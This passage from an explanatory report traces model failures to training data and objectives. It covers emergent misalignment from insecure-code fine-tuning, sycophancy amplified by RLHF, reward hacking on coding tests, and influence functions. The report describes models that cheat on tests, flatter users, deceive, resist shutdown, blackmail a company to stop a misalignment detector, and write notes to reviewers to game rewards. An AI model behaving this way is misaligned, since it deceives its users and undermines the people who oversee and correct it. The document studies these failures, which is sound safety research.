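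Here $\tau$ and $M$ are lower and upper limits on the size of the weights for those features, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the shift pushes against the weights, and $\sigma$ measures how random the shift is. $C$ is the classifier's highest score on familiar inputs. The result holds when scores are small enough for the shift to overturn them. If $\tau$, $M$ and $\sigma$ are all 1, $\gamma$ is 0.5 and $C$ is 5, the probability of an error is at least 46% with 20 irrelevant features and at least 98% with 50.

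More data can make the problem worse. In simulations with one useful feature and 299 irrelevant ones, larger datasets always improved accuracy on familiar inputs. But when some labels were wrong, they also lowered accuracy on new inputs, because they contained more wrong labels to memorise. It is unclear how often ordinary datasets cause a full reversal, because Sanyal and colleagues added the noise and the correlation to their photos, and a noise rate of 50% is extreme.

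### Insecure code and what it implies

Fine-tuning examples can also change a model's behaviour on subjects they never mention. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers containing security flaws that the users had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. In one example that Wen and colleagues reproduce, the code copies a file and then lets every user of the computer change it.

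The fine-tuned model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley's team had picked afterwards for their interesting results, and 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. The 6% figure is a better guide to how common the behaviour was.

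In the original study, Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on secure code. It did not become misaligned, so training on code was not enough to cause the effect. They also found no misalignment in a model fine-tuned on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes. This suggests that the effect depended on what the code implied about the assistant. A programmer who hides flaws in someone else's software may mean harm, but writing them for a lesson at a teacher's request doesn't imply that.

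Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) revisited the second control in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the teaching data and found significant misalignment when the test prompts resembled the training prompts, for instance by stating that a task was for educational purposes. The innocent requests had confined the misalignment to certain contexts instead of preventing it.

Diluting the bad examples had a similar result. When 20% of the fine-tuning data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary helpful answers, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to plain questions were misaligned. When the prompt also told the model to format its answer as a Python string, 22.3% were misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip,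 but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Training data unrelated to code or security can also cause broad misalignment. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field, they trained separate models on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers to the same questions. Wrong answers in every field caused broad misalignment, but correct answers did not. One model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice also caused misalignment, and other work has found misalignment in models that learned to get reward by cheating.

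These controls show that the content of the data matters, but the same data do not affect every model. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the insecure-code result in GPT-4o, but it appeared in both training runs for only two of 12 open models, which had 235 billion and 671 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment after insecure-code training in all four models it tested, which were also large. Wen and colleagues found that even within one model, the direction of the effect can depend on the pretraining checkpoint.

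### Old bird names and other harmless examples

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on outdated bird names could make it behave as if it were in the nineteenth century, even in contexts unrelated to birds. The old names are the likely cause because they are the obvious link between the data and that period, although the examples contain nothing harmful and the names do not state a date.

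*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for more cases of this kind. It found 6,575 small datasets that each made one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or recommending self-harm, clearly more common than in the same model before fine-tuning. The search favoured datasets that looked like ordinary fine-tuning data and whose effects were hard to predict.

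Machine-learning researchers read a sample of 64 datasets and tried to identify a behaviour that the data would cause. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and a leading language model was right 86% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning data should be easier to judge, since the search that produced these datasets selected for surprising effects. But developers do run into the problem. Ye and colleagues cite a business-skills dataset that was used to train Claude Opus 4.7 and was found, after the model's release, to have made it more dishonest. They also list cases in which sequences of numbers passed a trait from one model to another.

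### When earlier documents link two behaviours

The effect of fine-tuning can depend on what the model was trained on earlier. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Behavioral Couplings* by inventing characters, each with two unrelated behaviours. One, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. The researchers first trained models on 1,000 documents about a character, such as encyclopaedia entries and news articles, mixed with ordinary web text. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the two behaviours.

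After both stages, the other behaviour appeared in 23% to 93% of answers, depending on the character and the model. Models fine-tuned only to explain science like a rubber duck began urging users to let their friendships drift away. Training on the documents alone had no visible effect on the models' answers, and fine-tuning alone did not produce the other behaviour.

Any further fine-tuning might have brought out the second behaviour, so the researchers also trained one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, on similar behaviours that the documents did not describe:

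| Character | Documented behaviour used in fine-tuning | Linked behaviour | How often the linked behaviour appeared after fine-tuning on something similar instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Preferring owls | Preferring acacia trees | 0% (cats), 9% (eagles) |
| Quanquer | Interest in quantum mechanics | Wanting to conquer humanity | 0% (AI), 10% (chemistry) |
| Ducky | Explaining science like a rubber duck | Discouraging friendships | 0% and 4% (other styles of explanation) |

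In the same model, fine-tuning on the documented behaviour produced the linked one in 49% to 93% of answers. Links could also form a chain. Hahm and colleagues added documents about a second character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. Fine-tuning on rubber-duck explanations then led the model to recommend whisky in 64% of answers, although no single document mentioned both whisky and rubber-duck explanations.

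The researchers varied each stage separately, so the results are unusually clear evidence that both the documents and the later examples were causes. But the documents stated the links much more plainly than ordinary text would. The instructions for the Acaciawl documents specified that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree, which may explain part of the low rates for cats and eagles. It is still an open question whether such links form in realistic pretraining.

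### Whether fine-tuning selects a character

The persona selection model is one explanation for these results. It holds that a model learns during pretraining to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters, and that later training makes one of them, the assistant, the default. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) describes how this applies to fine-tuning on insecure code. An assistant that inserts security flaws may be malicious or sarcastic, so the fine-tuning strengthens those traits, which then influence its answers on other subjects.

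Bayes' rule gives an idealised version of this explanation. Each example multiplies the odds of one character against another by how much more likely that character is to have written it:

$$\frac{P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{helpful} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{helpful})} \times \prod_i \frac{P(\text{answer}_i \mid \text{malicious})}{P(\text{answer}_i \mid \text{helpful})}$$

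Suppose the odds of a malicious character start at 1 to 1,000, and that such a character is 50 times as likely as a helpful one to hide a flaw in a program. Two examples of hidden flaws raise the odds to 2.5 to 1, and three raise them to 125 to 1. If a teacher asks for flawed code, both characters are about equally likely to provide it, so the odds barely change. Similarly, outdated bird names raise the odds of a nineteenth-century writer, who is much more likely than a modern one to use them.

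The calculation also does not explain why a model would become malicious rather than careless, since a careless programmer might write flawed code as often as a malicious one. In that case, if carelessness were initially ten times as probable as malice, it would still be ten times as probable after 6,000 examples. To predict malice, we would therefore need to know which characters a model represents and how readily it adopts each one. The persona selection model also does not predict how coherent the resulting character will be.

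The most direct evidence comes from GPT-4o's internal activations. Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's activations for pretraining text, then looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. They found ten that could make the original model misaligned when strengthened and reduce misalignment in the fine-tuned models when suppressed. The feature with the strongest effect is active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that tell a model to play a role. How much its activity changed distinguished all the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones. Several of the other features relate to sarcasm.

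The model learned these features from pretraining text, so it could represent such characters before anyone fine-tuned it on bad advice. Sparse autoencoders also worked better here than in the detection test by Smith and colleagues, although Wang and colleagues already knew which behaviour they wanted to explain.

Wang and colleagues also undid the effect by fine-tuning on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. Such a quick recovery is easier to explain if the original fine-tuning changed which character the model adopted than if it taught the model a new set of views. But Dubiński and colleagues still found misalignment on code-related prompts after training on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat, so the recovery may have been less complete than it looked.

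Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned two open models on answers written in the voice of an evil character. The models became strongly misaligned but scored almost the same as before on a test of general knowledge. Fine-tuning on advice that was merely incorrect lowered those scores and caused almost no misalignment. This is evidence against the idea that misalignment is a side effect of learning false information. It is weaker evidence for the character explanation, because the evil answers were openly malicious and so left the models less to infer.

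Su and colleagues say a model acquires its character during fine-tuning, whereas *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that fine-tuning draws on something already in the model. The behavioural couplings support the second view, at least for characters described in the model's training data. Hahm and colleagues also brought out the linked behaviour with a prompt, without fine-tuning the model on either behaviour.

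Training a model on content related to bad characters does not always make it misaligned. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, could make up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned by strengthening features related to such characters. Fine-tuning on human-written documents related to those features did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs based on the same documents did. Under the character explanation, this could be because an answer is evidence about the assistant, while a document written by someone else is not. The phrasing of model-written text could also be responsible.

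### Rival explanations

Some researchers think that fine-tuning wears away a model's safety training, as the full title of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) suggests. Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for this, since models that started out better aligned lost more alignment. But when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o without safety training on bad advice, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, which is hard to explain if the effect comes only from losing safety training.

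Schreiber and Goldstein emphasise overtraining as a cause of the misalignment. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-code task after eight of 40 steps, or about 1,000 examples, and was not yet significantly misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided misalignment while preserving at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. This timing doesn't fit the simple odds calculation, in which a few examples are enough, although gradient descent need not follow Bayes' rule. Overtraining could explain when misalignment appears, but not why the model becomes malicious instead of merely incompetent.

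Dubiński and colleagues accept the idea of characters but doubt that there is only one. In their experiments, a model could behave well on ordinary questions but maliciously when the prompt mentioned fish. They suggest that fine-tuning can teach a model to adopt different characters in different contexts. Ye and colleagues list other possible explanations, including ordinary learning from data and the geometry of a model's activations. Each theory implies a different way of predicting side effects, and Ye and colleagues hope their collection will be large enough to test the theories.

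In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on unsafe medical advice in many different ways. The share of unsafe answers to new medical questions predicted the share on do-it-yourself questions, and this relationship followed nearly the same curve for all five models. Any of these theories would have to explain that regularity. Changing only the last few layers weakened the spread to other subjects, even when the model gave unsafe medical answers just as often. How far unsafe behaviour spreads therefore depends on which weights training changes as well as on the data.

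## Failures on new inputs that come from the training objective

The CoinRun agent had a correct reward and failed because the coin was always in the same place in its training levels. Other failures persist however much data developers add, because the objective gives the wrong behaviour a higher score. For example, if people rate flattering answers above accurate ones, collecting more ratings will train the model to flatter more reliably.

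Developers can tell these causes apart by changing the data while holding the objective fixed, as in the coin experiment, or by changing the objective while holding the data fixed. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) used the second method, training models by reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers and varying the reward for "I don't know". A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

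When retraining is too expensive, a thought experiment can help show whether the data or the objective caused a failure. We can imagine adding the new input to the training data and consider which behaviour would score higher. An agent that missed a moved coin would have earned nothing, so its data were at fault, whereas flattering one more user would have earned a model a higher rating, which puts the fault in its objective.

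Sycophancy can come from the training objective or from narrow training data. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a small Google model, Gemma 2B, on maths problems for which the user had already proposed a solution. The training answers praised the user, confirmed the solution and then worked through the problem. The user's solution was correct in every example, so every answer was accurate, but the model also learned to agree with users who were wrong.

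### How a small error in the reward grows

Reinforcement learning for language models usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the best possible solution by rewriting this expression as a constant minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and another distribution, $\pi^*$. The optimum is therefore $\pi^*$ itself:

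$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Training multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, and $Z(x)$ rescales the products so that they add up to 1. Physicists call the result the Boltzmann distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

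Suppose a model gives a flattering answer 10% of the time and a plain one 90% of the time. The two answers should get the same reward, but the flattering one gets 1 point too many. If $\beta$ is 0.25, the flattering answer's probability is multiplied by $e^4$, or about 54.6, so the weights are 5.46 for the flattering answer and 0.9 for the plain one. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives the flattering answer a probability of 5.46/6.36, or about 86%.

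| β | Multiplier for the flattering answer | Final probability from 10% | Final probability from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 45% | 6.9% |
| 0.25 | 54.6 | 86% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.96% | 99.6% |

A larger β limits the damage, but it also limits what the model can learn from the parts of the reward that are right.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that training can reduce flattery even when flattering answers score higher on average, if a few of the other answers have very high rewards. Suppose 10% of answers are flattering before training and all of them score 1, while 99% of the others score 0 and the remaining 1% score 2. Training with β = 0.25 raises flattery to 16%, but training with β = 0.2 lowers it to 7% because the answers that score 2 gain more.

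Like the cross-entropy argument, the formula assumes that training reaches the optimum, and it doesn't determine what the model does on prompts that never occur in training.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing the update three days after the release.

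OpenAI's GPT-4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI similarly blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

The reward formula shows how changing the weights could have this effect. Suppose the primary signal takes 1 point off a flattering answer and user feedback adds 1 point. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the total is −0.6, so at β = 0.25 the probability of a flattering answer falls from 10% to 1%. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the total is +0.2 and the probability rises from 10% to 20%. These figures are only an illustration, because OpenAI's account doesn't include the real weights or any measure of how often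 the model flattered people.

OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy. It also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials track thumbs-up ratings, among other things, so users' preference for agreeable answers could distort the trial results and the training reward in the same way.

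The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The update also added fresher data and changed how the model used memory. OpenAI called its account an "early assessment" and did not report retraining the model without the new reward, which would have tested the explanation directly.

### Why guessing pays

GPT-4o's problem came from a new reward, but a common way of grading answers may also cause problems. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this grading encourages models to state plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations.

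Kalai and colleagues trace the first hallucinations to pretraining, and show that they can arise even if the training text contains no errors. Suppose 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once. Statisticians use the share of items seen once to estimate how often the next item will be new, so about a fifth of further birthdays would be new to the model. A model that has learned how people write about birthdays, but not these particular dates, will fill in plausible ones. They therefore expect a pretrained model to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. It should rarely be wrong about the capitals of countries, which appear many times.

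The training data lacks the missing birthdays, but a model could still say that it doesn't know them. Later training could teach it to do so, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages this. A right answer scores 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ on average, so even a random birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher average score than "I don't know". Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave only partial credit.

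Their remedy is to subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer and to state this in the question. Guessing then pays only if

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{which means}\quad p > t$$

If $t$ is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last column adds the score if a wrong answer costs 1 point:

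| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers.

In a follow-up, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple remedy on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered a question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and gave no answer if they didn't. The researchers used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions:

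| Model | Accuracy without and with the check | Score with a 1-point penalty, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 |

Using the penalty instead of looking only at accuracy would change a developer's decision for all four models from rejecting the check to adopting it.

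Explaining the scoring to the models in the prompt also helped, and raised GPT-5's score without the check from 0.05 to 0.18. But with penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, lower than if they had never answered, even though the prompt stated the penalty.

These results show which models the grading favours, but not that the grading made any model guess. The causal claim is that developers use such scores to choose data, methods and models, which is likely but hard to test from outside. The experiment that varied the reward for "I don't know" during training is more direct evidence.

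### Goblins outside the setting that rewarded them

A reward can also affect behaviour on prompts to which it never applied. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one example, ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. After GPT-5.1 launched, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52% more common. The habit grew in later models.

ChatGPT then offered a choice of personalities, including a playful one called "Nerdy". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate in other answers. OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creature words higher.

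This reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but during training, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. For example, a rise from 1 in 100 answers to 1 in 20 with the prompt might accompany a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000 without it. Some of the model's answers also became fine-tuning data, which reinforced the pattern. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did.

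This is better evidence than OpenAI had for GPT-4o, because comparing answers to the same task shows what the reward favoured. By GPT-5.5, though, the data was at fault as well as the reward. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data, so the fix doesn't show how much the reward and the data each contributed.

### Cheating on tests and wider misbehaviour

Goblins are harmless, but rewarding a model for cheating may have more serious side effects. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) replicated an Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks began to misbehave elsewhere. Fine-tuning on insecure code has a similar effect, but these models learned from rewards on their own answers instead of from written examples.

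Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, for 24 steps on 103 programming problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong, so a correct program would fail. The prompt hinted that a program could cheat by exiting before the tests ran, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it was cheating almost every time by the end of training.

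The researchers then measured misbehaviour unrelated to programming. An automated auditor held conversations with the model based on 101 scenarios and scored them on eight measures, such as whether the model deceived users without being asked to. In a second test, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect misaligned AI. In a third, it worked for a trading firm and could gain influence by framing a colleague. The overall score averaged the auditor's eight measures and the results of the other two tests.

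Misbehaviour scores rose as the models learned to cheat, and ended between 0.25 and 0.36 in the five runs where they did. Scores did not rise in runs where the models never learned to cheat. Models trained on a repaired version of the task, where neither trick worked, also had lower misbehaviour scores than the models that cheated.

Cheating can lead to wider misbehaviour, but it doesn't always. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained other open models to cheat in a similar way. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes their results as consistent cheating but inconsistent misalignment, and reports cheating without serious misalignment in its own experiment.

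### The same reward with permission to cheat

Jose and Stastny repeated the training and changed only the prompt, adding a statement that cheating was acceptable. In one version, they told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. Each program earned the same reward as before, and the models still learned to cheat. But their scores for wider misbehaviour were very similar to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

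This is likely because permission changes what cheating implies about the assistant. Secretly cheating on a test is dishonest, so rewarding it may strengthen dishonesty in general. If the assistant has been told it may cheat, it is following instructions, like the assistant that wrote insecure code at a teacher's request.

In a separate paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) suggest that this works because a prompt that already explains a behaviour raises the probability the model gives to the training examples, so there is less pressure to change the model in general. In next-token training, the slope of the loss with respect to the correct token's raw score is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the token's probability. If a model gives the correct Spanish token a probability of 1%, the slope is −0.99. If the prompt says that the assistant speaks Spanish and this raises the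 probability to 95%, the slope is only −0.05.

Tan and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" and later prompts did not, the model still often wrote in capitals but almost never in Spanish.

They also taught a smaller model to write in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". A prompt that relied on such an association could prevent the model from picking up the habit only after it had learned the association. This is good evidence that the effect depends on what the model has learned to associate with a prompt. But the evidence comes from fine-tuning on written examples, so it supports the explanation of the cheating result only indirectly.

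Another possible explanation is that the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training examples, so training no longer strengthens a cheating character. This comes from a comment in the online discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, apparently by a member of Wichers's team. In tests by Wichers and colleagues, prompts that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before fine-tuning were generally better at preventing the model from learning it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. However, one of their most effective prompts produced no cheating before fine-tuning, which doesn't fit this explanation well.

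### Whether permission only hides the behaviour

Permission may also work by tying the behaviour to the training prompt. Riché and Warncke argue in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that any fixed prompt can have this effect, even one unrelated to the behaviour. The model learns the behaviour as a response to that prompt, so the behaviour disappears in tests without the prompt.

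This can't explain all of the results. Tan and colleagues tried a prompt worded much like a successful one but without any mention of the flawed code, and it failed to prevent misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* also found that prompts describing the bad behaviour worked better than placebo prompts. The strongest prompt reduced misalignment from about 7% to between 0.2% and 0.3%, and some of the protection remained when the prompt was present during testing.

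But the protection is incomplete. Prompts not used in training, such as "You write insecure code", could still bring out broad misalignment in Tan and colleagues' protected models. Golechha and colleagues found the highest average misalignment in models that had received a "please hack" prompt, although low rates and wide margins of error make that result hard to interpret.

Small changes to a prompt's wording can also matter. To prevent sycophancy in the maths task, Wichers and colleagues told the model during training to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct. Changing "behave" to "respond" made the prompt much less effective. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* notes that a model can stop agreeing with false claims without correcting them. In its tests, such prompts rarely led to genuine correction.

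### Permission learned from documents

The permission experiment is strong evidence that the objective alone does not determine behaviour. The programming problems and the reward stayed the same, and the models learned to cheat with or without permission, but they behaved differently outside those problems. The reward formula allows this because its optimum depends on both the reward and the starting model's response to the prompt.

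The broader claim that data and objective together determine behaviour could still be true, because the permission is part of the training text. But predicting the outcome from that text requires knowing what the model already associates with cheating. Another experiment by Jose and Stastny shows how easily such a prediction can go wrong.

Researchers wrote roughly 56,000 documents explaining that reward hacking helps developers find and repair weaknesses, and trained the model on them before the coding tasks. Afterwards, the model spoke more favourably of reward hacking than the original model did, even when challenged in a debate, and judged its own cheating more favourably. But when it learned to cheat under a prompt that didn't give permission, its misbehaviour scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than in any of the cheating runs without the documents. Part of this gap existed before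 the coding tasks, because the documents alone had made the model more willing to disrupt the monitoring system.

The method did work for a link that the model had not already learned. Another 19,000 documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After training on these documents and then learning to cheat, the model cited consequences as the reason for its ethical choices significantly more often. Neither the documents nor the cheating had much effect alone. This pattern resembles the linked behaviours that Hahm and colleagues created.

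Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add an association more easily than they can override one from pretraining, such as the link between cheating and bad character. They tested only one model on one set of coding tasks, and their 200 million tokens of documents about permission were tiny compared with the trillions in pretraining. A larger or more specific collection might have worked.

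## Tracing a particular failure back to its cause

Jose and Stastny chose what to change and then measured the effect. A developer investigating a failure has to work backwards, from one bad output to its source in one of several stages of training. Possible causes are easy to find, so finding one is only weak evidence that it caused the failure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the company froze its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month to overhaul them, and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as opportunities to cheat and misconfiguration.

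### Retraining without the suspected data

The most decisive test is to retrain the model without the suspected data, keep everything else the same, and see whether the failure disappears. Zech and colleagues ran this kind of test when they varied the pneumonia rates, and so did Langosco and colleagues when they moved the coin, but their networks were small. Training a leading language model is too expensive for a developer to repeat for every suspected cause.

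A single retrained model may also differ from the original by chance. Suppose a model misbehaves on 4% of test prompts, and a copy retrained without the suspected data misbehaves on 1%. If the rate has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between runs that differ only in the random seed, two such runs will be at least 3 points apart nearly 30% of the time. With ten runs on each side, chance would very rarely produce a 3-point gap between the averages, but the developer would have to train the model 20 times.

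If exactly one dataset out of 1,000 caused the failure, about ten retraining runs could find it, because each run could rule out half of the remaining candidates. This method fails when two datasets can each cause the failure alone. Removing either one leaves the failure in place, just as switching off either part of the A-and-B network left its output correct. Removing a dataset tests whether it is necessary for the failure, while adding it to a clean model's training data tests whether it is sufficient, and the two results can differ.

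Restarting from a saved checkpoint takes less compute. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. The company discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from a checkpoint that had not learned these habits. It attributes the notes to other tasks whose prompts did mention a reviewer. The checkpoint's lack of these habits is good evidence that the model learned them during those three days, but because the company changed several tasks at once, the restart can't show which of them was responsible.

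### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate what would happen if one training example were missing, without retraining. Let $z$ be the training example, $z_{\text{test}}$ the bad output under investigation, $n$ the number of training examples and $L$ the loss. The estimated effect of removing $z$ is

$$\Delta L(z_{\text{test}}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

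The calculation runs from right to left:

- The gradient of the training example, $\nabla L(z)$, shows how strongly the example was pulling on each weight. At the end of training the pulls of all the examples balance, so removing one lets the others move the weights.
- The Hessian $H$ is a table of second derivatives, which measure how sharply the average loss curves as the weights change. Its inverse converts the missing pull into a distance. Weights move further where the loss is flat than where it is steeply curved.
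- The gradient of the test loss, $\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})$, converts that movement into a change in the loss on the bad output.

A simple example is a model with one weight, θ, that estimates a quantity from the readings 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6. If the loss is half the squared error, the best θ is the mean, which is 2. At this θ, the gradient of the loss for the reading of 6 is 2 − 6 = −4, and the curvature of the average loss is 1. The method therefore predicts that removing the 6 will change θ by ⅕ × 1 × (−4) = −0.8. The mean of the remaining readings is 1, so the true change is −1.

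| Readings removed | Predicted change in the mean | True change |
|---|---|---|
| The 6 | −0.8 | −1 |
| One of the 1s | +0.2 | +0.25 |
| All four 1s | +0.8 | +4 |

The predictions are too small because the method uses the curvature of the loss on all five readings, although removing a reading also removes its share of the curvature. Without the 6, four fifths of the curvature remains, and dividing the predicted −0.8 by 0.8 gives the correct −1. This error would be negligible for one reading in a million, but it can be large for a group, as the last row shows. Removing a single 1 changes the mean only slightly because the other three remain, so the sum of the four small influences is far below the effect of removing all four together. The same problem arises when thousands of web pages repeat one false claim.

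The last step of the calculation can add a further error. Suppose the output under investigation is the model's estimate for a new reading of 1. The loss there is 0.5 and its slope is 1, so the method predicts that removing the 6 will lower the loss by 0.8. The true fall is 0.5, the most possible because the loss can't go below zero. The method still ranks the single readings correctly, with the 6 four times as influential as any of the 1s. That may be enough for an investigator who only wants to know which examples to look at first.

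### Why the estimates get worse in large networks

The mean sits exactly at the only minimum of its loss, but a language model's loss has no single minimum, and training stops before reaching one. As a result, the gradients of the training examples don't sum to zero, and some of the predicted change in the parameters would have happened anyway with more training.

The Hessian is also far too large to compute. A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with a billion billion entries, which would fill about two million terabytes at two bytes each. Researchers have to approximate it, usually by ignoring most of the interactions between weights.

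Many weights barely affect the loss, so the curvature in their direction is close to zero, and dividing by it gives very large estimates. The usual remedy is to add a small constant, called damping, to the curvature. Suppose one weight has a curvature of 0.001 and both its gradients are 0.1, while another has a curvature of 1 and both its gradients are 1. Before the division by $n$, the first weight contributes 0.01/0.001 = 10 to the estimate and the second contributes 1. With damping of 0.01, the contributions are 0.91 and 0.99. Damping stops the nearly flat weight from dominating the estimate, but the training data don't determine how much damping is right.

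A deeper difficulty is that retraining a large network may not lead back to the same region of weights. Qin and colleagues found that the random seed alone could determine which grammatical rule a small model learned. An influence function describes a slight adjustment to the existing model, so it can't predict a jump to a different rule. Fine-tuning also moves a model's weights away from a minimum of the pretraining loss, which makes a failure harder to trace when its source lies in the pretraining text.

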